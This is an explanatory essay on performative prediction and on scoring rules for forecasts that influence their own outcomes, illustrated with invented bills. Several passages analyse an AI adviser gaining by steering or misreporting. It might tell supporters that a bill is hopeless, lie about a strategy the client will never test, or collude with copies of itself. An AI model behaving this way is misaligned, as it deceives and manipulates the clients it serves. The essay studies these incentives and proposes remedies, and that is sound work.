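In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because it looks good only on data it has produced. They prove that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. Suppose supporters' money raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% when the forecast p is 0% to 90% when it is 100%, so that g(p) = 0.10 + 0.8p. The slope is below one, so retraining converges to 50%. The performative risk is 0.10 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.10 at either 0% or 100%. Every retraining that starts below 50% raises the forecaster's average loss, although each new model is the best fit to the latest data.

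Miller and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex (to have no separate valleys) if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. For our bills, that means a slope of at most 0.5. Bill A's slope is exactly 0.5, so its risk is a straight line. Above 0.5, a strongly self-fulfilling forecast can have its lowest risk at both extremes. Self-defeating forecasts like those for Bill B don't produce separate valleys, because a negative slope makes the curve bend upwards more.

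Where the risk is convex, a forecaster could find the optimum by repeatedly changing her forecasts slightly and keeping the changes that lower the loss. This takes a lot of data, so Miller and colleagues propose a method with two stages:

1. Publish randomly varied forecasts and use the results to estimate how outcomes respond.
2. Use the estimated response to calculate the loss of every possible forecast, then publish the best one.

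In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method needed a few thousand cases to converge, while the method of small changes hadn't fully converged after a million. The base data came from real borrowers, but the researchers invented a convenient rule for how borrowers reacted to the model, and real lobbyists might not follow such a rule.

The first stage measures the forecaster's influence, which is useful whatever she does afterwards. The second stage is harder to defend for an AI adviser, because a developer who minimised performative risk on Bill A would get a system that tells supporters to give up, even if nobody intended to oppose the bill.

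Miller and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not be the only goal, and suggest adding a term for the outcomes themselves to the loss. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.3 for every bill like Bill A that fails, the optimal forecast changes from 0% to 100%. Retraining would still converge to 40%, because it treats the existing outcomes as fixed, which makes the penalty the same for every candidate model. A developer who wants a forecaster without political goals might see that as an advantage of retraining.

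Fybish and Susnjak describe this as a dispute between an "appraisal" view, that a forecast's influence can be valuable, and a "mitigation" view, that it should be counteracted. They report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects both because the first can let values undermine a model's credibility and the second can mean giving up real benefits.

The reward for steering also depends on what the forecaster predicts. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the forecaster predicts an election margin, and a large predicted lead discourages people from voting. If a single forecast shifts the margin but doesn't change how uncertain the margin is, the squared error is lowest when the forecast is self-consistent, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering. Steering is rewarded with Bills A and B because a yes-or-no outcome becomes more predictable as its chance approaches 0% or 100%. An adviser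 that forecasts the number of votes for a bill may therefore have less reason to distort its forecasts than one that forecasts passage. Changing the scoring rule can also remove the reward.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The optimal forecast for Bill A is badly miscalibrated, which might suggest aiming for calibration instead. A forecaster can always achieve it with the randomised forecasts that Perdomo proposed in 2025. His standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. She chooses a set of tests, such as whether her errors are larger for bills from the majority party or for forecasts above 70%, and her average error must be close to zero on every one.

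One suitable algorithm keeps a running total of past errors, with more weight on similar bills and similar forecasts. It publishes 100% if forecasts near 100% have been too low, and 0% if forecasts near 0% have been too high. Otherwise it looks for a forecast in between at which the weighted errors cancel out. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the saved models at random for each new bill. Quadrupling the number of past bills roughly halves the proven upper limit on the error.

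Forecasts that pass the right tests are also performatively stable, so they have the same weaknesses as other stable forecasts. In Perdomo's example, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it will pass every test that varies smoothly with the forecast, but with a loss of about 0.25, the worst possible. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have a loss of only 0.01.

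Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to "steer" outcomes as well as match them. This follows if the goal is to minimize loss, but an adviser's client wants to learn how likely the event is. In his example, the probability of the event really is close to 50% after a 50% forecast, so the client has learned something true. A forecaster who publishes 0% gets a better score because her forecast nearly prevents the event. Whether that is an improvement depends on the event, which the score doesn't take into account. His result is a good reason not to treat calibration as proof that a forecast is useful, but a weaker reason to let an adviser steer outcomes.

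### Learning from all the past data

Several recent papers relax the requirement that reactions be smooth and weak. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) keeps a limit on sensitivity but defines it differently, so that the developer can ensure convergence by choosing a suitable value for one of the model's parameters.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo drop the limit entirely. They consider "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time ends up almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, is one such algorithm for losses with enough curvature. Recall the opponents who mobilise only above 50%, cutting a bill's chance from 80% to 20%. A forecaster who starts at 20% and retrains only on the latest round will alternate between 80% and 20%. If she retrains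 on everything, her forecasts after the first will be

80%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 56%, 50%, 54.3%, 50%, …

and will settle ever closer to 50%. Farina and Perdomo proved that choosing at random among the models produced along the way gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The proof is short because a no-regret algorithm has, by definition, almost matched every fixed model on the record that its own forecasts created. The rest of the argument shows that luck averages out.

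The forecasts in this example settle near 50%, but the share of bills that pass keeps alternating between about 80% and 20% from one round to the next, depending on whether the forecast was exactly 50% or slightly higher. A developer who monitored only the model's parameters would think that the feedback had stopped.

Using all the past data can also slow convergence when reactions are smooth. For Bill A, the fifth model would forecast 34.5% instead of 38.8%, because its training data would still include bills that passed under earlier forecasts. A forecaster therefore has to know roughly how people react before deciding how much old data to keep.

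The no-regret result extends to several companies that forecast the same events and influence each other's data. Earlier theorems required the companies' combined influence to be small, which becomes less likely as more of them enter the market. The no-regret result also holds when people react to a forecaster's whole history instead of just her latest model, but it then guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on average over the period. Stability and optimality coincide in the example with the 50% threshold, and Farina and Perdomo leave open when else this happens.

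Each of these methods requires the forecaster to release many models. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo argue that this is often the real limitation, since a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of cases a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models, much as the forecaster found 50% by halving an interval. For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of e, it needs roughly d × ln(1/e) releases, far fewer than earlier methods when e is small. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. If reactions are smooth and ρ is at most 1, the forecaster can average the mixture of models it produces into a single stable model. This works even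 when ρ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever.

For legislation, even this many releases would take too long. A model with 50 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 would need about 50 × 4.6 = 230 releases, ignoring constant factors, or 460 years at one release per Congress. A forecaster could shorten the process by predicting committee votes, which happen sooner than enactment, or by using a model with very few parameters.

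## Choosing a score that does not reward steering the outcome

Retraining may take decades to reach a self-consistent forecast for a legislature. A forecaster who already understands how people react could publish one right away, but the way she is scored may discourage her. Under the Brier loss, her best report for Bill A is 0%, although 40% is the only forecast that would be correct. A client who wants the correct forecast has to score her differently. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each requires something that isn't always available in politics.

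### Why honesty stops paying

Let H(p) be the average score of an honest forecaster under a proper scoring rule when the chance of the outcome is p, with higher scores being better. Under the Brier rule, H(p) = −p(1 − p). This is −0.25 at 50% and rises to zero at 0% and 100%, because near-certain outcomes are easier to forecast. H curves upwards for every strictly proper rule.

Reporting p when the true chance is q earns, on average,

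H(p) + H′(p)(q − p),

where H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. This is a straight line that touches the curve at p. If q is fixed, the line can't rise above the curve at q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. But if q = g(p), raising the forecast slightly changes her average score at the rate

H″(p)(g(p) − p) + H′(p)g′(p),

where H″ measures how sharply the curve bends and g′ is the slope of the response function. The H″ part rewards her for moving the forecast towards the true chance. The H′ part rewards her for moving the true chance towards a value where honest forecasters score better. At a self-consistent forecast the H″ part is zero but the H′ part usually isn't, so she can gain by changing her report. Unless her best report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

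p − g(p) = g′(p) × H′(p) ÷ H″(p).

For the Brier rule, H′ ÷ H″ is simply p − 0.5. The error therefore equals the slope of the response multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. Every response in this table has the same self-consistent forecast, 40%:

| Response g(p) | Best-scoring report | True chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 + 0.05p | 39.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| 0.32 + 0.2p | 36.7% | 39.3% | 2.7 points |
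| 0.24 + 0.4p | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| 0.20 + 0.5p (Bill A) | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.60 − 0.5p (Bill B) | 42.5% | 38.75% | 3.75 points |

Weak influence causes only a small distortion. With a slope of 0.2, the forecaster lowers her expected loss by less than 0.001 when she reports 36.7% instead of 40%. To detect that gain by trial and error with the usual 80% power, she would have to try each forecast on about 470,000 bills. For a gain of 0.04, as with Bill A, she would need about 830 bills for each forecast. A forecaster who can calculate the effect of her own report doesn't need to experiment.

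### How far the best report can stray

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For any such rule and any self-consistent forecast other than 0% or 100%, some response with a slope below one makes a different report score better. They also found that, for smooth responses drawn at random, the best report is almost never self-consistent.

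Their limits on the error are more useful to a client. Under the Brier rule, the report with the best expected score differs from the true chance by at most half the slope. If the slope is below one, that report differs from the self-consistent forecast by at most the slope divided by 2 × (1 − slope). For Bill A, the first limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20.

The size of the error also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It limits the error to about 0.22 times the slope. For Bill A, the best report becomes 17.6% and the true chance 28.8%, so the error is 11 percentage points instead of 20.

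In simulations of yes-or-no forecasts with straight-line responses, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at higher slopes, because nearly any forecast comes true when the response is close to one for one. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random responses for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. In those runs, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The responses were random and often strong, so the figure is weak evidence of how far a forecaster would stray in a real legislature.

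### Making errors expensive enough

The formula for the error implies that the error is tiny if H′ ÷ H″ is tiny everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that an exponential rule achieves this for yes-or-no forecasts, provided that the client knows an upper limit on the slope. One such rule is H(p) = e^(kp)/k, for which H′ ÷ H″ = 1/k. With k = 50, the best report for Bill A is 42%, and the true chance is 41%. For Bill B, they are 39.3% and 40.3%. A larger k would bring each report closer to the true chance.

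The drawback is that the stakes vary absurdly with the true chance of the event. If k = 50 and misreporting by one point costs the forecaster a cent when the true chance is 40%, the same mistake costs about $220 at 60% and $4.9 million at 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that an AI trained on such a rule could become much worse at forecasting in the range where mistakes carry small penalties.

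One experiment gives that worry some support. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model separately under five proper rules, using 7,076 questions about past news events. No forecast could affect the answers, so in theory all five rules rewarded the same honest report. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the logarithmic rule had an average calibration error of 0.043. The model trained on a rule that concentrated its rewards on forecasts near 50% had an error of 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so part of the difference may be luck. But an exponential rule with k = 50 would spread its rewards far more unevenly than any of the five.

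The exponential rule also scores some self-consistent forecasts higher than others. In the earlier example, the bill's supporters react sharply to forecasts around 50%, so forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would all come true. The rule gives its highest score to 80%, while the same rule with −k in the exponent gives its highest score to 20%. A developer who chose between them for technical reasons would also be choosing whether the forecast pushes the bill towards passing or failing.

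### Three outcomes are harder than two

Suppose the forecast covers three outcomes: the bill becomes law, passes only one chamber, or passes neither. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can then bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth for every response with a given slope.

With two outcomes, the forecaster can only misreport upwards or downwards, and the exponential rule penalizes both heavily. With three outcomes, she can misreport in more directions. Three probabilities that add up to 100% correspond to a point in a triangle, and H is a bowl-shaped surface above it. In the proof, a forecaster misreports sideways, along a line of equal height on the bowl, and her readers react in a way that pushes the true probabilities uphill. The score is nearly flat in the sideways direction, so the misreport lowers her score very little, while the uphill movement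 raises it. A steeper bowl doesn't help because it also increases the reward for moving uphill.

Asking two yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the bill will pass a chamber and whether it will become law, doesn't avoid the problem, because the sum of the two scores is also a proper scoring rule for the same three outcomes.

The error that the theorem proves unavoidable is small. For a slope of 0.5, the construction in the proof guarantees a distance of only about 0.006, or roughly half a percentage point. A well-chosen rule for three outcomes might therefore still be good enough, though nobody seems to have found one.

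### Paying a fee and auditing the forecast

A client could also punish bad forecasts directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the square of the forecaster's misstatement. In the simplest version, the chance of the event drifts towards the forecast, as it does for Bill A. Let w be the strength of the audit, so that misstating the chance by d costs w × d²/2 on average. If s is the slope of the response and p* the self-consistent forecast, the best report under the Brier rule is

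p* + s(2p* − 1) ÷ (w + 2 − 4s),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With s = 0.2 and no audit, this gives the 36.7% in the table. An audit of strength 1 raises the best report for Bill A from 0% to 30%, and one of strength 10 raises it to 39%. No finite penalty gets it to 40%, because the Brier rule goes on rewarding predictability.

Chan therefore suggests dropping the score. The client pays a fixed fee and relies on the audit alone, so the forecaster has nothing to gain from steering and does best by reporting the truth.

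The auditor has to recognise a misstatement, which is difficult because anyone who knew the right forecast wouldn't need to buy one. An auditor can sometimes catch a human forecaster by comparing the published number with internal documents. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose a similar penalty on an AI system, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one.

In Chan's second version, extreme forecasts push the chance back towards 50%, as when a favourite's supporters stay home. If an event has an 80% chance and the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance falls to 69%. Chan still treats 80% as the honest report, although only a forecast of about 73% would match the chance after publication. An audit based on Chan's definition would therefore penalise a forecaster for publishing the accurate figure.

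### Scoring only the gap

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility theorem. Suppose a committee chair can hold a vote in March, when a bill has a 50% chance of passing, or in June, when it has a 25% chance. A forecaster gives a probability of passage for each month. The chair will move the vote to June only if the June forecast is at least 40% and the March forecast is no higher than 40%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the vote happens in March and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says 40% for both months, the chair picks June and her expected loss is only 0.21, although both forecasts are wrong. Misreporting still lowers her expected loss if the chair ignores her a third of the time and picks a month at random.

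The theorem generalises this trick. For essentially any ordinary rule, one that grades a forecast by a single outcome, some reaction makes a false report score better than a true one. This is consistent with the result about exponential rules, because Boeken and colleagues allow reactions of any kind, including sudden jumps, while the exponential rule relies on a known limit to the reaction's slope.

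Their remedy is for the client to grade the forecaster only on the squared gap (p − g(p))² between her forecast and the true chance. The other part of the average Brier loss is due to luck. It rewards predictable outcomes, and it is the only part that gives her a reason to steer. The client can't observe g(p), but two bills are enough to estimate the squared gap without bias.

Suppose two bills are independent and alike, and the forecaster publishes the same p for both. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a bill that passes and 0 for one that fails. Her loss is

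(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Each factor averages p − g(p). Because the bills are independent, the product averages (p − g(p))². For two bills like Bill A and a forecast of 40%, the possible results are:

| Result | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.36 | 16% |
| One passes | −0.24 | 48% |
| Both fail | 0.16 | 36% |

The average loss is zero. If she publishes 0% instead, each bill passes 20% of the time, and her average loss is 0.04. So 40% scores better than 0% here, whereas it scored worse under the Brier rule. A forecast of 40% also scores best for Bill B, where it is the only one with an average loss of zero.

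With n alike bills, of which a share ȳ pass, the general formula is

(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ) ÷ (n − 1).

The subtraction is necessary because a client who used only (ȳ − p)² with two bills would leave half of the reward for predictability in place, and the best report for Bill A would be 20%. Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula for numerical outcomes, which would suit a forecast of how many votes a bill will get.

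A single pair provides almost no evidence about a forecaster's skill, because the loss on one pair typically differs from its average by 0.24, while a ten-point gap adds only 0.01 to that average. Grading 100 similar bills as one group is about ten times as precise as grading them as fifty pairs. The noise doesn't change which report has the best average score, but it makes learning from the score slow.

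### Does politics offer two such bills?

Two bills with the same text are seldom both independent and equally likely to pass. A House bill and its Senate companion may have identical texts, but the same party leaders and lobbyists can decide whether each one passes. Copies of one bill in two state legislatures are more independent, but success rates vary widely from state to state.

A shared source of money is enough to defeat the method. Suppose one group of supporters funds both of two bills like Bill A, or neither, with probability p. The bills now tend to pass or fail together, which adds 0.25p(1 − p) to the average loss. The total is

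(0.2 − 0.5p)² + 0.25p(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.05p,

which is lowest at 0%. The incentive to tell supporters that their bill is hopeless has come straight back.

The client must also choose the pairs before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, the forecaster could give 50% to both a bill that is sure to pass and one that is sure to fail. If the client then paired them because their forecasts matched, the forecaster's loss would be (0.5 − 1)(0.5 − 0) = −0.25, which is better than the zero she would get for honest forecasts.

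Someone who forecasts hundreds of local elections would find suitable pairs more easily than someone who forecasts major bills. Even then, the score does not favor one self-consistent forecast over another. For the bill that could settle at 20% or 80%, both forecasts have an average loss of zero, so the forecaster can choose either.

Heitzig regards that freedom as the real danger, since a capable system could learn to use it. He would have the system report a range determined by a rule set in advance. Under mild assumptions, the range runs from the chance of passage if nobody hears a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from that starting point. For Bill A, that is 20% to 40%. For the bill with two stable forecasts, it is only 20%, because the bill's supporters do nothing when they hear no forecast. A variant that must include every self-consistent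 forecast would give 20% to 80%. Both versions remove the system's choice but give the client a vaguer answer. For Bill A, 40% would have been right, but the range doesn't show which of its values is correct. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting ranges, so a developer would have to enforce his rule in some other way.

### Grading what the forecast cannot touch

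Ordinary scoring works again if the forecast can't affect the event that decides the score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives as examples a decision made before anyone reads the report and a stand-in for the outcome that already exists when the report arrives. A client might seal the forecast until after the vote, or grade it against a head count that party whips finished the day before the forecast arrived.

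A sealed forecast, however, estimates what would happen if nobody read it. For Bill A, the honest answer is 20%. Heitzig objects to such questions because someone who reads the answer no longer lives in the world it describes. A client who has measured how the outcome responds to published forecasts could still convert the sealed forecast into a public one. With a slope of 0.5, a sealed forecast of 20% implies a public one of 40%. The score would then reward honesty only in the sealed forecast, and the published number would be only as good as the estimate of the slope.

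### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each one her own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score rises and the gain cancels out, so she can profit only by being more accurate than the others.

In a simple example, two forecasters publish p₁ and p₂ for Bill A, the supporters respond to the average, and the client uses the Brier rule. If both publish 0%, each receives zero. If one switches to 40%, the average forecast is 20% and the bill's true chance is 30%. Her expected loss is 0.22 and her rival's is 0.30, so she receives the difference, 0.08. Her best report is 40% whatever her rival publishes.

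This protection depends on readers seeing both forecasts. Suppose that supporters see only the first forecaster's number and that her rival reports 40%. Any number the first forecaster publishes will then be as far from the true chance as her rival's, so she will score zero. If the response were steeper than 0.5, she would gain by pulling the outcome away from her rival's forecast.

Hudson considers forecasters who predict how likely each outcome would be under each action open to a client. The client believes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action that then looks best. If the forecasters' scores always sum to zero, then in every Nash equilibrium between them the client chooses the action that is truly best, and the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve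 this.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by steering. Suppose two forecasters both know a bill's chance of passing in March, but the first knows that its chance in June is 70%, while her rival believes it is 50%. A vote in June would give her an expected advantage of 0.2² = 0.04, and a vote in March would give her none. She therefore has a reason to push for June, even if March would suit the client better. Hudson names unequal information as the main theoretical gap in the method.

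Collusion matters less if it includes only some of the forecasters. If the client averages three or more forecasts, partial collusion can even help, because a group can correct a misleading average that no single member could shift. An agreement among all the forecasters is more dangerous. Their scores always add up to zero, so as a group they lose nothing by publishing 0% for Bill A. If they all want the bill to fail, the client's only protection is that one of them might break the agreement to gain 0.08.

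Two copies of the same AI model may not need an agreement to undermine the score. If each expects the other to give the same answer, both expect to score zero whatever they publish, so the score gives them no reason to choose 40% over another number. Hudson's training method holds one copy's answers fixed while it adjusts the other's. That removes the problem from the training calculation, but a model might still reason about its copy once it is in use. Copies also tend to share mistakes, as traders do when they follow the same forecast.

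Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models gain from influencing the client's choice. Models trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions that the client took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then dropped sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the client's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. When the two sets of answers came from slightly different versions of the model, it did this faster than training in a world where forecasts had no influence. Nobody has shown that the method works with real clients and real events.

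Prediction markets also make forecasters compete. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a market's equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight. Many of the thin markets on congressional races don't meet that condition.

### Comparing the scores

| Method | What the client needs | Outcomes covered | Remaining incentive to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic score | One result per forecast | Any for the logarithmic score; categories for Brier | Grows with the slope of the response |
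| Exponential score | One result and a limit on the slope | Yes-or-no only | Very small, but it favours one extreme if several forecasts are self-consistent |
| Fixed fee and audit | An auditor who can recognise a wrong forecast | Yes-or-no in Chan's model | None if the audit works |
| Gap score | Two or more independent, alike cases per forecast | Yes-or-no and numerical | None, unless the cases share funders or leaders |
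| Sealed forecast | A result that the forecast can't affect | Any | None, but the number may be wrong once published |
| Zero-sum score | Rival forecasters with equal information | Any finite list | None in equilibrium, but it can return with unequal information or collusion |

For most bills, the Brier score is probably good enough. Steering can distort the report by at most half the slope, so if a ten-point change in the forecast moves a bill's chance by no more than half a point, the distortion is at most 2.5 points. Kang's estimates of lobbying's effect would put the typical bill far below that. The more elaborate scores are worth considering for a contested bill with a few rich and attentive readers. The client should first measure how much the forecast changes such a bill's chance, because an exponential score requires a limit on the slope, and a sealed forecast is of little use to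 the public without an estimate of the slope.

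## Forecasting what happens under each course of action

A single forecast is hard to get right and hard to score, partly because one number has to cover everything people might do after reading it. An adviser can instead give a conditional forecast, which is a separate forecast for each action someone might take. For Bill B, the adviser can give a 60% chance of passing if opponents stay quiet and a 10% chance if they mobilise. Opponents who read this may change their plans, but both figures stay right whatever they decide. The figures for Bill A are 70% with the supporters' money and 20% without it.

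A conditional forecast can be correct even when no single number could be. In the earlier example, opponents mobilised whenever the forecast was above 50%, which cut a bill's chance of passing from 80% to 20%. A correct forecast for that bill is 80% if opponents stay quiet and 20% if they mobilise. Boeken and colleagues solve their epidemic puzzle the same way, by forecasting many infections without social distancing and few with it. They compare this to the UN climate panel's forecasts of global temperature under different levels of pollution.

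A forecast can change the outcome and still be accurate. Suppose the passage of Bill B would cost its opponents $10 million. They learn from the conditional forecast that mobilising is worth $5 million, so they will almost certainly pay $500,000 for a campaign. The bill then has a 10% chance of passing, compared with 40% under the self-consistent single forecast.

Conditional forecasts are also less useful to a bystander. An investor who wants to know how likely Bill B is to pass also needs m, the probability that opponents will mobilise, because the overall chance is 0.60 − 0.5m. If the adviser publishes a forecast of m, opponents may react to that as well, so the forecast could again change the outcome.

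### Is every route on the list?

The figures for each course of action stay right only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. If a forecast affects a vote only by changing what opponents decide to do, someone who knows what they did can ignore what the forecast was. But if the forecast also affects a newspaper's coverage, and that coverage affects the vote, the forecast can change the result even when the opponents' decision stays the same.

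Boeken and colleagues proved that a diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through a listed action. The chance of passage under each action then doesn't depend on the forecast, so that chance is the correct forecast. If some route bypasses the listed actions, the diagram alone can't rule out a reaction along that route that makes every forecast wrong. For example, the newspaper might turn undecided members against the bill whenever the forecast is favourable.

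A leak can do less damage than this. Suppose a newspaper reports Bill B's forecast for the case where opponents stay quiet, and some donors whom the adviser hadn't listed give money with probability equal to that forecast. Their money would raise the bill's chance by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. If the adviser publishes 60%, the true chance with quiet opponents is 66%. The self-consistent forecast is 66.7%, since 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.667. The conditional forecast is performative again, but its slope is only 0.1, compared with −0.5 for the single forecast.

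In politics, a forecast can affect the outcome in many ways other than through the listed actions. Undecided members may read it and join the likely winner, or a committee chair may drop the bill. The listed actions can also be too vague. Opponents who read that the bill has a 60% chance if they stay quiet may mobilise harder than they would have after reading 30%, so "mobilise" covers several actions with different effects.

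The adviser can close a leak by adding the missing decision to the list. With the donors included, Bill B needs four forecasts: 60% and 70% if opponents stay quiet, and 10% and 20% if they mobilise. But each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of forecasts, so ten decisions would require 1,024. Most of those combinations will have occurred too rarely in past bills for anyone to forecast their results well. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify assuming that nothing leaks.

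### Opponents fight the bills they fear

Even with a complete list of actions, the adviser has to estimate what each one causes. Past records can mislead it, because opponents often fight the bills they fear, and they are more likely to fear a bill that looks set to pass.

Suppose an archive contains 100 strong bills and 100 weak ones. Opponents fought 80 of the strong bills but only 20 of the weak ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

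| | Strong bills that pass | Weak bills that pass | Pass rate in the record | Pass rate if all 200 got this treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents fight | 50% of 80 | 10% of 20 | 42% | 30% |
| Opponents stay quiet | 80% of 20 | 20% of 80 | 32% | 50% |

In the record, bills that opponents fought passed 10 percentage points more often than bills they left alone. Yet fighting lowered every bill's chance of passing, by an average of 20 points. The record makes fighting appear to help bills pass because most of the bills that opponents fought were strong. Kang's energy data had a similar problem.

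An adviser that published 42% and 32% as its conditional forecast would be telling opponents that their campaigns help the bills they dislike. If opponents believed this and stopped campaigning, 50% of the bills would pass, not the forecast 32%. A conditional forecast copied from the record can therefore be performative even if the list of actions is complete.

The adviser could avoid the error by comparing bills of similar strength, but that strength must be measured from before the lobbying began. Opponents may also have chosen their targets using private head counts that no archive contains. Choosing at random which bills to fight would remove the link between a bill's strength and the campaign against it, but few opponents would agree to leave a threatening bill alone for an experiment.

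### Only the chosen strategy gets a grade

An adviser that knows the true effects of every action may still have a reason to misreport those effects. Suppose a client wants a bill to pass. Strategy X gives it a 50% chance, and strategy Y gives it a 10% chance. She will choose whichever strategy has the higher forecast, and she grades the adviser by Brier loss.

If the adviser is honest, the client chooses X, and the adviser's expected loss on its forecast is 0.25. If the adviser claims that X has only a 5% chance of success, the client chooses Y, and the adviser's expected loss falls to 0.09. Nobody will discover the lie, because the client never tries X. Over many such bills, the adviser's forecasts for Y would be perfectly calibrated. If passage is worth $10 million to the client, the lie costs her $4 million on average.

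Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the client always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that the adviser both leads the client to the best action and reports honestly about it. As Hudson explains, symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they don't build in the client's preferences.

With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's average score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function H(p), where p is the probability of one of the outcomes. If the rule also treats the two outcomes symmetrically, then H(p) = H(1 − p), so the average score is lowest at 50%. An adviser scored by such a rule therefore does better on average when the client takes a 10% chance than when the client takes a 50% chance.

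The client can escape this result by changing one of its conditions. She can stop always choosing the action that looks best, pay the adviser according to how well the outcome suits her, or hire rival advisers. Hudson's zero-sum contest uses rival advisers, but it gives them little reason to be accurate about strategies the client rejects. In a stricter version, the client always takes an action that the advisers disagree about, if there is one. Both advisers then do best by being honest about every action. But if one of them makes an honest mistake about a terrible strategy, the client has committed herself to trying it.

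### Choosing by lottery

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the client choose an action at random, giving every action some chance. She then divides the adviser's score by the probability she gave the chosen action. Suppose she gives the better-looking strategy a 90% chance and the other 10%. If the less likely strategy is chosen, the adviser's loss is multiplied by ten.

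The table compares an honest report with the false one under three arrangements. Lower losses are better for the adviser.

| Report for X and Y | No lottery | Lottery, ordinary loss | Lottery, reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 5% and 10% (false) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The lottery alone isn't enough, because the adviser still gains by steering the client towards Y. With reweighting, each strategy's probability cancels out, so the expected loss is the loss for X plus the loss for Y, and the adviser gains nothing by changing the odds.

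Chen and colleagues also proved that the client can't leave any action out of the lottery. If two advisers disagreed only about an action that had no chance of being chosen, their reports would earn the same whatever happened, so the payment would give neither of them a reason to report truthfully about that action.

The first drawback is that the client sometimes takes a bad action on purpose. Choosing Y one time in ten lowers the average chance of passage by four points, which costs her $400,000. Choosing Y one time in a hundred costs $40,000, but she must then multiply the score by 100 whenever she chooses it. Her largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability of choosing Y approaches zero.

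Chen and colleagues turn this into a budgeting rule. If the largest payment before reweighting is $2,000 and the client has $40,000, each strategy needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. With two strategies, she can take the better one 95% of the time. With more than 20, she can't give each one a 5% chance, so no lottery would fit her budget.

The client must also keep her promise to randomise after reading the forecasts. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who learns which of two software developers is faster won't credibly agree to a lottery that might select the slower one. A party leader is even less likely to let chance decide whether to whip a vote. The client can also randomise only her own decisions, so a supporter of Bill B can't arrange for its opponents to mobilise at random.

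The lottery has one further advantage, which is that it solves the problem of misleading records too.

### Paying the adviser by the client's result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the client take the action that looks best. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its result, the client follows the recommendation, and the adviser receives a share of her gain. If action X has a 50% chance of producing a $10 million benefit and action Y has a 10% chance, an adviser with a 1% share would expect $50,000 from recommending X and $10,000 from recommending Y.

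A fixed share rewards a good recommendation but not an accurate forecast. To get both, the client can sell shares at a range of prices. Suppose she offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the bill passes, the first for one cent, the second for two cents, and so on. An adviser that recommends X and believes the bill then has a 50% chance of passing will buy shares until the price reaches 50 cents, which reveals its forecast. It expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommended Y, which it believes would give the bill a 10% chance, it would stop at 10 cents and expect a profit of 45 cents.

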